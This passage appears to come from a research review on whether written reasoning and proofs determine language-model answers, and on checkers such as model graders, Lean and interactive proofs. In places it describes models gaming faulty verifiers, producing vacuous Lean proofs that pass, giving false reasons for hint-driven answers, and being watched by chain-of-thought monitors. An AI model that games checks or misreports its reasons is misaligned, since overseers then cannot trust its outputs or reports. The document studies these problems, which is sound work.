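| Random walls, swapped records | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rose in every case, but validity rose only slightly in one model and fell by almost half in another. For the random-wall model with correct records, the share of all test mazes with both a right path and a valid record fell from about 46% to 39%, so that model's entire gain in accuracy came from paths with invalid records. This is unsurprising if the training rewards only the solution, as most such training does according to *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026).

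The length of a record is also a poor guide to how much work a maze required. When the Wilson model solved Wilson mazes, longer A\* searches almost always went with longer records (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on random-wall mazes the correlation was only 0.02. On 100 grids with no maze, the model solved five and often kept writing until its 32,000-token limit.

### Scrambled proofs in school mathematics

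Puduppully and colleagues tried similar changes on the iGSM school mathematics problems. Besides models with clean and swapped proofs, they trained one without proofs and several with partly shuffled proofs. To shuffle 30% of a proof, they pooled the tokens from the first 30% of its sentences and put them in random order. In the manatee problem, the first two of the five sentences become a jumble of numbers, symbols and pieces of words, and the last three stay readable.

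The table gives the percentage of right answers. Training covered up to 15 operations, and always answering zero would score about 15%.

| Training proofs | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
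| Swapped | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models trained on shuffled proofs learned to write a jumbled block followed by normal sentences, so none of their proofs passed the checker. Shuffling 10% made no difference to the answers, but this is a mild change because it garbles only the first sentence or two. A proof has to begin with a quantity that depends on no other, and the model can find the value of that quantity in the problem.

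With 30% shuffled, the model never wrote a valid proof, but at 15 operations it still gave three times as many right answers as the model without proofs. The readable part of its proofs evidently still helped. With 50% shuffled, it still beat the model without proofs at 15 operations, but the two were about equal at 20. With 75% or more shuffled, the benefit was gone.

Swapped proofs didn't help. The model still answered 81.7% of all problems with up to 15 operations correctly, but most of these problems were short, and the model without proofs scored 87.6%. Choosing swapped proofs with the right number of operations didn't improve the results.

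### Why the two studies disagree

Swapped text raised accuracy from 10% to 83% on Wilson mazes but lowered it slightly in iGSM. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ in how much computation has to run in sequence. The unfamiliar mazes have a different structure but the same grid size, while a harder iGSM problem adds operations that depend on earlier ones. If so, the content of the steps would matter more once the model can't do all the operations in a single pass through its layers.

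Their results at different levels of difficulty fit this explanation:

| Operations | Clean proofs | No proofs | Swapped proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 94.4 | 82.3 |
| 9 | 100 | 72.9 | 56.7 |
| 11 | 100 | 48.9 | 29.7 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 24.7 | 19.9 |

On short problems, all three models do equally well, so the content of the proof makes no difference. On problems with 11 operations, clean proofs raise accuracy by about 51 percentage points over answering directly.

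This explains only part of the maze result. If a model can find a path without useful written steps, the model trained on paths alone should have solved far more than 10% of the mazes. The swapped records must have helped in some way that swapped iGSM proofs did not.

The form of the answer may also matter. An iGSM answer is a single number, so the model has to finish the calculation before it writes the answer. A maze answer is a list of moves, and the model can write one move and use it to work out the next. The path may therefore provide the written steps that an irrelevant record doesn't. Asking the maze models only for the length of the path would test this.

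A second useful experiment would test swapped records on longer searches. Valmeekam and colleagues tested the effect of length on a Wilson model trained on correct records. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% at the trained lengths to 16.2% on the longest searches, and the share of correct paths with valid records fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. If swapped records stopped helping on longer searches, the two studies would largely agree.

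### How far the conclusion reaches

Kambhampati and colleagues argue from the maze study and related work that the text before an answer need not mean anything to a reader, and that researchers should stop calling it reasoning or thinking. They accept that the text improves answers, but suggest that it may do so as a learned addition to the prompt, which needn't be readable.

They also cite experiments with people. In one, training on long traces from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate models, but participants rated those traces the least interpretable. In another, people who saw a trace or its summary alongside an answer became more likely to accept wrong answers. This is direct evidence for the danger that Gontier and colleagues warned about in 2020.

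The evidence supports not trusting an answer just because its proof looks convincing, but it doesn't support the claim that the content of proofs is generally irrelevant to the answer. In iGSM, the model with clean proofs answered 58% of the 23-operation problems correctly, while the one with swapped proofs did little better than always answering zero.

### Cutting off the reasoning of large models

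Changing a trained model's reasoning is easier than retraining a large model on swapped reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models with 14 to 26 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science questions. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately.

The answer usually settled well before the reasoning ended. Typically, the model's confidence stayed low for many sentences and then jumped to nearly its final level after one sentence. The researchers call this sentence the commitment boundary. For Gemma 4, it came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Later sentences often expressed doubt or rechecked the result, but the answer seldom changed.

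The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems by up to five in either direction. The model kept its answer 61% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and 95% of the time when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed 50% of the numbers, the model kept its answer 27% and 72% of the time, respectively.

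The comparison favours the second condition, where the model still had the intact reasoning from before the boundary, whereas in the first it had only the damaged part. Even so, the model changed its answer in 28% of cases when half of the later numbers were wrong. The later text can therefore influence the answer, although Scalena and colleagues conclude that it has little or no impact.

The experiments also excluded every case where the model was right without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence only moderately. The results therefore show where the useful part of the reasoning is, when there is one, but not how often a model needs reasoning.

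### Removing and replacing it

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) measures how often models change their answers when their reasoning is removed or replaced with wrong reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The largest change was 52% of answers, for Gemma 2 9B on questions about sports. Wrong reasoning changed answers more often. On the Anachronisms task, it changed more than half of every model's answers, although reasoning contributed less to accuracy there than on any other task.

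So the models could answer the Anachronisms questions without written reasoning, but they still followed the reasoning when it was wrong. A test that only removed the reasoning would suggest that the answers hardly depend on it, while a test that only replaced it would suggest that they depend on it heavily. Reports of such tests need to specify whether the researchers removed the reasoning or replaced it.

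### Letting the model continue after an edit

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning partway through and let the model carry on. They used nine open-weight models and, for mathematics, 600 problems that all nine had solved. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia.

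The models usually still reached the right answer. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right", went back to the problem and continued correctly.

This doesn't show that the model bypassed its reasoning, because it could repair the damage in writing before it answered. The repairs were often long. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled the length of the reasoning on average.

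The most consistently harmful edit was paraphrasing the earlier steps without changing their meaning. The share of sentences in the reasoning that expressed doubt fell from about 15% to about 8% after a paraphrase, and the models made more mistakes. The rest of the reasoning can therefore depend on the wording of earlier steps as well as their content, and a validity checker would never detect this dependence.

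### Hints that go unmentioned

Models are easier to influence when the question has no correct answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of the lists of scientists. The researchers then inserted a hint into the reasoning telling the model to leave him out, either for a mild reason, such as pseudoscientists misusing his name, or out of hatred for humans.

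Across 50 such questions, the expected name remained in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's answers with the extreme hint and 44% with the mild one. For two Qwen3 models, it remained in 7% to 14% of answers. The answers therefore depended strongly on the inserted text.

When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models gave the reason in the hint in 1% to 18% of cases for extreme hints and 14% to 71% for mild ones, depending on the model. They often gave some other explanation, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. These figures cover explanations given after the answer, not the reasoning that precedes it.

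An important influence on a model's answer can be missing from its reasoning. Hao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave biased answers, but the bias didn't appear in their reasoning. Editing a proof can't rule this out, because an answer may depend on every step of its proof and also on something in the prompt that isn't in the proof.

### Reading an answer from damaged reasoning

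The answer can depend heavily on the reasoning but much less on the order of its words. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, three large models had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately from a finished chain of reasoning. They scored 78–91% with the intact chain, 62–90% with all its words shuffled, and 0–4% without it. On multiple-choice science questions, removing the chain lowered accuracy less, from 58–79% to 36–47%.

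Most of these chains contain the answer, so the model often only has to find it. When the researchers masked every occurrence of the right answer, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. Even the remaining correct answers may not require much reasoning. For example, one problem asks for the sum of all number bases that meet a condition. The chain lists the bases, 21 and 49, and "21 + 49" stays visible when the answer, 70, is masked.

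Accuracy stayed at 91.3% when the researchers inserted "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer occurred, so the model doesn't just pick the most frequent candidate. Masking all the letters didn't reduce accuracy, but masking the digits reduced it to zero, as expected when the answer is a number.

This experiment tests how a model reads a finished chain. The models had written each chain in order, with the earlier steps available as they wrote each new one. A model that can read the result from shuffled words might not have been able to find it by writing the words in that order.

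### When a task requires written steps

An invalid or unreadable proof can still contain useful computation. For example, the iGSM model with 30% shuffled proofs calculated many answers that the model without proofs couldn't. Puduppully and colleagues therefore distinguish text that helps compute an answer from text that correctly derives it. They also point out that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written proof is invalid.

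A model may not need meaningful text to do useful computation if it can do the work in parallel. Puduppully and colleagues cite experiments in which filler tokens worked almost as well as written reasoning on a parallel task, although the dots in the bracket puzzles lowered accuracy. Filler doesn't give the model intermediate results to read back, so it can't replace steps that have to run in sequence.

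The answer should depend most on the written steps when the task is too long for the model's layers to handle alone. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, which found that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when a task requires written reasoning. A researcher can estimate whether a task requires written steps by training a model to answer without them. In iGSM, direct answers were perfect at 4 operations and mostly wrong at 15, so written steps are far more likely to matter for the longer problems. A low score for direct answers doesn't prove that the steps are necessary, because better training might raise it.

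A proof can be wrong even when the model needs to write it to reach the answer. Problems with 23 operations are where the iGSM model trained on clean proofs most plausibly relied on its written steps, yet nearly a third of its right answers to those problems came with invalid proofs. A monitor reading those proofs would see the text that helped produce the answer but could still get a false account of why the answer is right.

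## Adding a checker to obtain a guarantee

A trained model by itself is at best reliable on average. If its excess loss is small and a new problem resembles the training problems, most of its outputs on such problems will be valid, but any particular proof may still be wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but he can't tell whether 42 is right. A written explanation may not help, because a model can also explain a wrong answer convincingly, so he needs a proof he can check.

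### What soundness adds

A checker is sound if it never, or almost never, accepts a proof of a false answer. This has to hold for every possible proof, not just the kind a particular model tends to write. An accepted proof is then equally good evidence whether it comes from a mathematician or a tiny model that usually gets its proofs wrong. When the model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it, and the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one.

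To be useful, a checker must be complete as well as sound, because a program that rejects every proof is also sound. Completeness means that every right answer has at least one proof the checker accepts. The model still has to find such a proof. At level 10 of the family puzzles, no form of training produced more than 7% valid proofs, so a system that allowed one attempt per problem would give no answer to at least 93% of these problems.

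The proof certifies only its own conclusion, and the model may write something else after ANSWER. At level 3, the short forward models often gave a wrong answer after a valid proof. The program therefore has to compare the stated answer with the proof's conclusion, or use the conclusion as the answer instead. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), on logic problems in ordinary language, uses a format in which the conclusion of the last step must be the answer that the model has chosen. Every step lists the earlier statements it uses, its conclusion and the one rule of predicate logic that is meant to justify it.

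A gap in the checker's rules also breaks soundness. For example, the checker that Puduppully and colleagues used for school mathematics accepted steps that combined the right quantities in the wrong way.

### Drawing several proofs

With a checker, even a model that is usually wrong can solve many problems. A program samples a proof, checks it, and tries again until a proof passes or it has made n attempts. If each draw has an independent probability v of containing a valid proof and the right answer, then

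> chance that at least one draw passes = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for three values of v.

| Valid draws (v) | 1 draw | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 63% |

These figures assume that v is the same for every problem. In practice, some problems are easy for a model and others are impossible, so its failures are concentrated on certain problems. Suppose v averages 20% because the model succeeds on 40% of draws for half the problems and never succeeds on the other half. Ten draws per problem then solve about 50% of the problems instead of 89%, and further draws add almost nothing. In the extreme case, greedy decoding, every draw produces the same proof, so ten draws are no better than one.

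Repeated sampling helps little when problems are too hard for the model. On the 100 hardest algebra problems from Jiang and colleagues, each model failed all 6,400 attempts, so its average chance of success per attempt was very probably below 1 in 2,000.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Now suppose that the checker accepts every valid proof but also a share f of the invalid ones. Among the proofs it accepts,

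> share that are invalid = (1 − v) · f / (v + (1 − v) · f)

With f at 5%, this share is 17% when the model's proofs are valid 20% of the time, and 83% when they are valid 1% of the time. So the checker is fairly useful on easy problems, but most of the proofs it accepts on hard ones are invalid. More attempts also increase the chance of accepting an invalid proof. If the model can't solve a problem at all, there is a 99% chance that at least one invalid proof passes in 100 independent draws.

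Training a model against a faulty checker can make f larger, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a deliberately simple task in which a model has to replace six digits with two-digit codes from a table. Each code is made up of ones and twos, and the checker tests only the last one. Random guessing gets the last code right one time in four, but all six right only once in 4,096. The model earns the same reward whether it gets all six right or only the last, so it gains nothing by learning the first five. One of the training methods in the paper therefore adds audits that use the true answers.

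### Scoring one step at a time

The weakest kind of checker is a model trained to estimate whether a step is valid. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) describes an early system that uses one, NLProofS, built for proofs in ordinary English. NLProofS receives a statement to prove and a set of facts, some of which may be irrelevant.

In earlier systems, a model that could see the statement it had to prove often invented steps to reach it. With the statement hidden, the model wrote valid steps that didn't reach it. Yang and colleagues let the model that writes the steps see the statement, but had a second model judge each step from its premises and conclusion alone. They trained this second model on valid steps from human-written proofs and invalid steps generated automatically.

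A proof's score is the lowest score among its steps. A search program generates several possible next steps, scores them, and keeps exploring partial proofs until it finds no further improvement. On EntailmentBank, a set of proofs by human experts, this raised the share of completely correct proofs from a previous best of 27.7% to 33.3% when the input included irrelevant facts.

A high score is only an estimate. Using the minimum step score also makes long proofs look better than they are, because it doesn't account for how small errors compound over many steps. Because the search looks for the highest score, it will also tend to pick steps that the scorer overrates.

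*NATURALPROVER* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2022), another system from the same year, did not check whether its proofs were valid. It fine-tuned GPT-3 to write mathematical proofs and gave it the titles of theorems and definitions that a correct proof would use. When choosing among several possible next steps, the system favored those that mentioned more of these titles and to which the model assigned higher probability. Mathematics students judged 32% of the resulting proofs correct, compared with 13% from a fine-tuned GPT-3 without the titles or the search. The students still had to read the finished proofs to identify the correct ones.

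### Grading whole proofs with a model

Later systems grade complete proofs and use the grades for training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list the faults in a proof of a competition problem and score the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof gets 0. Mathematicians supplied reference scores, and the model's reward depended on how far its score was from theirs.

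A grader could still give a flawed proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores did not become less accurate. These ratings come from the model that supplied the reward, so they are weaker evidence than a separate assessment by experts would be.

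The researchers then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. It had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and its reward, as long as it kept to the format, was

> reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

where the quality is high only if the model predicts the grader's score and reports real faults. A worthless proof with a perfect admission that it is worthless earns 0.24. The same proof with a claim that it is flawless earns nothing. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns the full 1. The model therefore does best by finding and repairing faults before it finishes, but it still gains something by admitting those it can't repair.

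For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians who assessed the results credited it with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks.

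The benefit of running 64 checks depends on whether their errors are independent. If a grader misses a flaw on 90% of readings and its errors are independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of missing the flaw on all 64. If it misses the flaw because it lacks the relevant mathematical knowledge, it may miss it every time. Requiring all 64 checks to pass also rejects some correct proofs. A grader that wrongly faults a correct proof on 1% of readings would pass it on all 64 only 53% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

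*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses the same principle and accepts a proof only if all eight checks accept it. Its grader reached an F1 score of 82.1 out of 100 and clearly beat GPT-5.5. An F1 score combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs into one number, so users can't tell from it how often a wrong proof passed, which is what they need to know.

Graders also become less reliable on very difficult questions, where users need them most. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one language model defend an answer while another questioned it and then accepted or rejected the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers shrank sharply, and the verdicts were little better than chance. The paper attributes this to the checking model's lack of knowledge. Model graders can improve training and help select proofs,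 as the competition results show, but they don't guarantee soundness.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean can provide a guarantee. A proof that passes Lean's check establishes the formal statement, provided that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the inferences, works correctly.

The kernel alone can't guarantee that a model has proved the intended theorem. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands for a missing proof, and a file containing it can still compile. A model could also replace the theorem with an easier one and prove that. Jiang and colleagues therefore reject any proof that contains the placeholder, and compare the text of the theorem and its definitions with the original. Zhou and Li also require that the compiled proof rest on no unproved assumption. When they gave their 218 problems to a seven-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs,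 177 of its outputs ended in "sorry" and only 18 passed. The Lean check rejected all the unfinished proofs, some of which a grader of ordinary prose might have given credit.

Lean can also supply the training reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with one for each tactic. Because later tactics depend on earlier ones, the method counts every tactic after the first error as an error too. The model still gets credit for a good beginning if the proof fails.

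By October 2026, a small model with the right tools could obtain certificates for a large share of routine problems. Zhou and Li's system, which leaves the arithmetic and the Lean text to other programs, obtained them for 2,132 (60%) of the 3,536 problems from a public collection that their pipeline could grade. It produced no certified proof for the other 40%, so a user would know not to rely on it for those problems.

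Using a checker requires someone to translate the problem into Lean and the model to write in a language with far less training data than English. Partly for this reason, most of the AI systems at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad worked in ordinary language, whereas those in 2024 had used formal methods (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Discover and Prove*).

### Proofs by question and answer

In an interactive proof, the checker sends questions to a prover and accepts or rejects the claim based on the replies, instead of reading a finished proof. This makes it possible to check some claims whose written proofs would be far too long to read.

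Suppose a colour-blind woman wants to know whether two balls have different colours. She hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks a friend whether they have changed places. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and is right half the time. The chance of twenty right answers in a row is then about one in a million. Because the friend can't see the coin tosses, this is true however clever or dishonest the friend is.

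The soundness error is the small remaining probability that the checker accepts a false claim. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, calls soundness perfect when no proof can make the checker accept a false claim. It also describes argument systems, whose weaker guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. In these systems, there may be proofs of false claims that the checker would accept, but finding one would take too long.

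A system that retries rejected claims has to account for the soundness error on every attempt. If the error is one in a million per run, the probability that the checker accepts a false claim at least once in 100 attempts is up to about one in 10,000.

### Models that prove their own answers

In *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025), Amit and colleagues combine interactive proofs with language models. They define a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then gets a fixed checker to accept it. People write the checker for one task and prove it sound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this approach with most earlier work on provers and verifiers in machine learning, which used their interaction mainly to train models to write text that is easier to check.

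Let F(x) be the right answer to problem x. The checker V has soundness error s if, for every problem x, every wrong answer y and every prover P,

> probability that V accepts y after questioning P ≤ s

The prover may have unlimited computing power and know the checker's code. Completeness requires an honest prover that always gets the checker to accept the right answer. The checker must also use less computation than the honest prover, because otherwise it could solve the problem itself.

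The model is judged by a different quantity, its verifiability:

> verifiability = probability that V accepts the model's answer to a problem drawn from a given distribution

Verifiability is an average over problems, like ordinary accuracy, but the checker's soundness holds for every problem. On unfamiliar problems, verifiability may fall to zero, but the checker V still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. A model with verifiability β is therefore right at least β − s of the time.

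#### A checker for greatest common divisors

The experiments use greatest common divisors. Take 212 and 159, whose greatest common divisor is 53. The model writes 53 and then, as its proof, two integers called Bézout coefficients, here 1 and −1. The checker tests two things:

1. 53 divides both 212 and 159.
2. 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first test shows that 53 is a common divisor. The second shows that there is no larger one, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 53. A claim that the answer is 51 fails the first test, while a claim that it is 1 passes the first but can't pass the second, since every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The soundness error is zero, and the checker doesn't need to ask any questions.

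The model writes its answer before the proof, the opposite of the order Gontier and colleagues chose, so the proof's only purpose is to let the checker confirm the answer.

#### Two ways to train the model

The first method, Transcript Learning, resembles the training in the family puzzles. Researchers collect transcripts of accepted exchanges and train the model to predict the prover's part of each one. The training raises the probability that the model assigns to a transcript, rather than the logarithm of that probability, as ordinary training does. Reproducing an accepted transcript is one way to be accepted, so raising this probability raises a lower bound on the model's verifiability.

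An honest prover can generate the transcripts if it runs fast enough. Researchers can also start with a solution and construct a problem to fit it, much as the CLUTRR generator builds a story from an answer. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such problems may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general method.

Transcript Learning provably reaches a verifiability of 1 − ε, on average over training runs, after a number of examples proportional to C²/ε², where C is the number of tokens the prover sends. By this bound, a proof twice as long needs four times as many examples. But the theorem assumes that the objective has no misleading local peaks, which isn't true of neural networks in general, so it is more useful for understanding what affects learning than for predicting how well a real model will do.

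In the second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model writes an answer and a proof, and training makes that output more likely if it passes the checker. This method doesn't need transcripts, but the model must already pass sometimes, because rejected outputs lead to no update. Training the model with Transcript Learning first can get it to that level.

Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is now common, as an implementation of their method. Many of these rewards, like the accuracy reward in DeepSeek-R1, compare the model's answer with a stored one. This comparison works only in training, because a user with a new question has no stored answer.

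#### Results

The model had 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. The table gives percentages for 1,000 new pairs of numbers. Because the checker never accepts a wrong answer, the last column is the difference between the first two.

| Training | Right answers | Right and proved | Right but unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 | – | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8 | 60.3 | 38.5 |
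| Transcripts, then reinforcement | 98.9 | 78.3 | 20.6 |
| Transcripts with working | 98.6 | 96.0 | 2.6 |

All the models found answers easily but had much more trouble proving them. The checker would have refused almost 40% of the answers from the model given plain transcript training, even though nearly all the refused answers were correct. Reinforcement learning lowered this share but took four million training iterations, compared with 100,000 for the other methods.

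Models did best when they wrote the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the coefficients, before the proof. A simple program removes these steps before the proof goes to the checker, so mistakes in them don't matter unless they lead to wrong coefficients. Models also proved answers for some pairs of numbers that need more steps than the training examples showed. Writing out the steps helped the models find the proof, for the same reasons that a proof can help a model find an answer.

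Computing greatest common divisors doesn't require a neural network, and each new task needs its own checker and, with current methods, its own model. In principle, interactive proofs exist for any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But for most questions people ask a language model, nobody has defined a right answer precisely enough to write a checker.

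### When the formal statement is wrong

A formal proof establishes only the formal statement, which usually has to be translated from a question in ordinary text. The kinship checker could rely on stored relations, but a system that had to extract them from a crowd-written story could misread who "their grandmother" is and then produce a valid proof from the wrong relations.

Even benchmarks prepared by experts contain mistakes of this kind. Liu and colleagues had Lean specialists check miniF2F, a collection of 244 mostly competition problems, and the specialists repaired about 15 statements that didn't match the original question. They repaired about 20 more in FIMO, which has 149 problems proposed for the Mathematical Olympiad. In the larger collections that models translate into Lean, usually only another model has checked that the statements match.

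One of the faulty statements came from a 1962 Olympiad problem that asks for all values of x with a certain property. The formal version required a proof that every such x lies in a given range, but not that every number in the range has the property. Lean would therefore also accept a proof for a range that is too wide, even though that answer would be wrong.

### Finding the answer before proving it

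Another defect of the 1962 statement is that it already contains the answer. Most formal benchmarks turn "find the value" into "prove that the value is 70", so a model only has to prove the answer, while a student would first have to find it. Liu and colleagues call this format Easy Mode. In their Hard Mode, the Lean file has two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof. Roughly four in five miniF2F problems have an answer to find.

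In their system, a general model, GPT-OSS-120B, solves the problem in ordinary language, checks and corrects its solution up to 30 times, and writes the answer into the Lean statement. A specialised model then has 32 attempts to prove the completed statement. If the statement is faithful to the question but the answer is wrong, no proof exists, so the system gives no answer instead of certifying a wrong one.

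The table shows how far each half got on the problems that have an answer to find.

| Benchmark | Problems | Right answer found | Answer found and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F-Hard | 197 | 197 | 168 |
| PutnamBench | 340 | 293 | 19 |
| CombiBench | 45 | 32 | 1 |
| FIMO-Hard | 70 | 43 | 0 |

The paper's abstract reports that the system proved 36 PutnamBench theorems in Hard Mode. The other 17 were ordinary proof problems, with no answer to withhold.

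On PutnamBench, the system found 86% of the answers but proved fewer than 6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that formal proof is the bottleneck. That is probably right, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model can find the right answer by a partial argument or a good guess, and nobody graded the reasoning behind the 293 answers. The benchmarks are also public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

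A single model asked to fill both gaps solved only 57 problems on miniF2F-Hard, counting those without an answer to find, compared with 201 for the divided system. It also produced proofs that Lean accepted but that didn't answer the question. For example, a model asked for all x with x² = 4 can define the answer as "the set of all x with x² = 4" and prove that this is correct. Soundness doesn't rule this out, because the proof is valid and the statement is true. Liu and colleagues had to find and exclude such cases by hand.

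In the divided system, the specialised model can't do this because its input never includes the gap for the answer. The general model could still write the same kind of empty answer into the statement. The task therefore has to specify the allowed forms of an answer, such as an explicit number or a list of intervals, and a program has to check the answer's form before Lean checks the proof.
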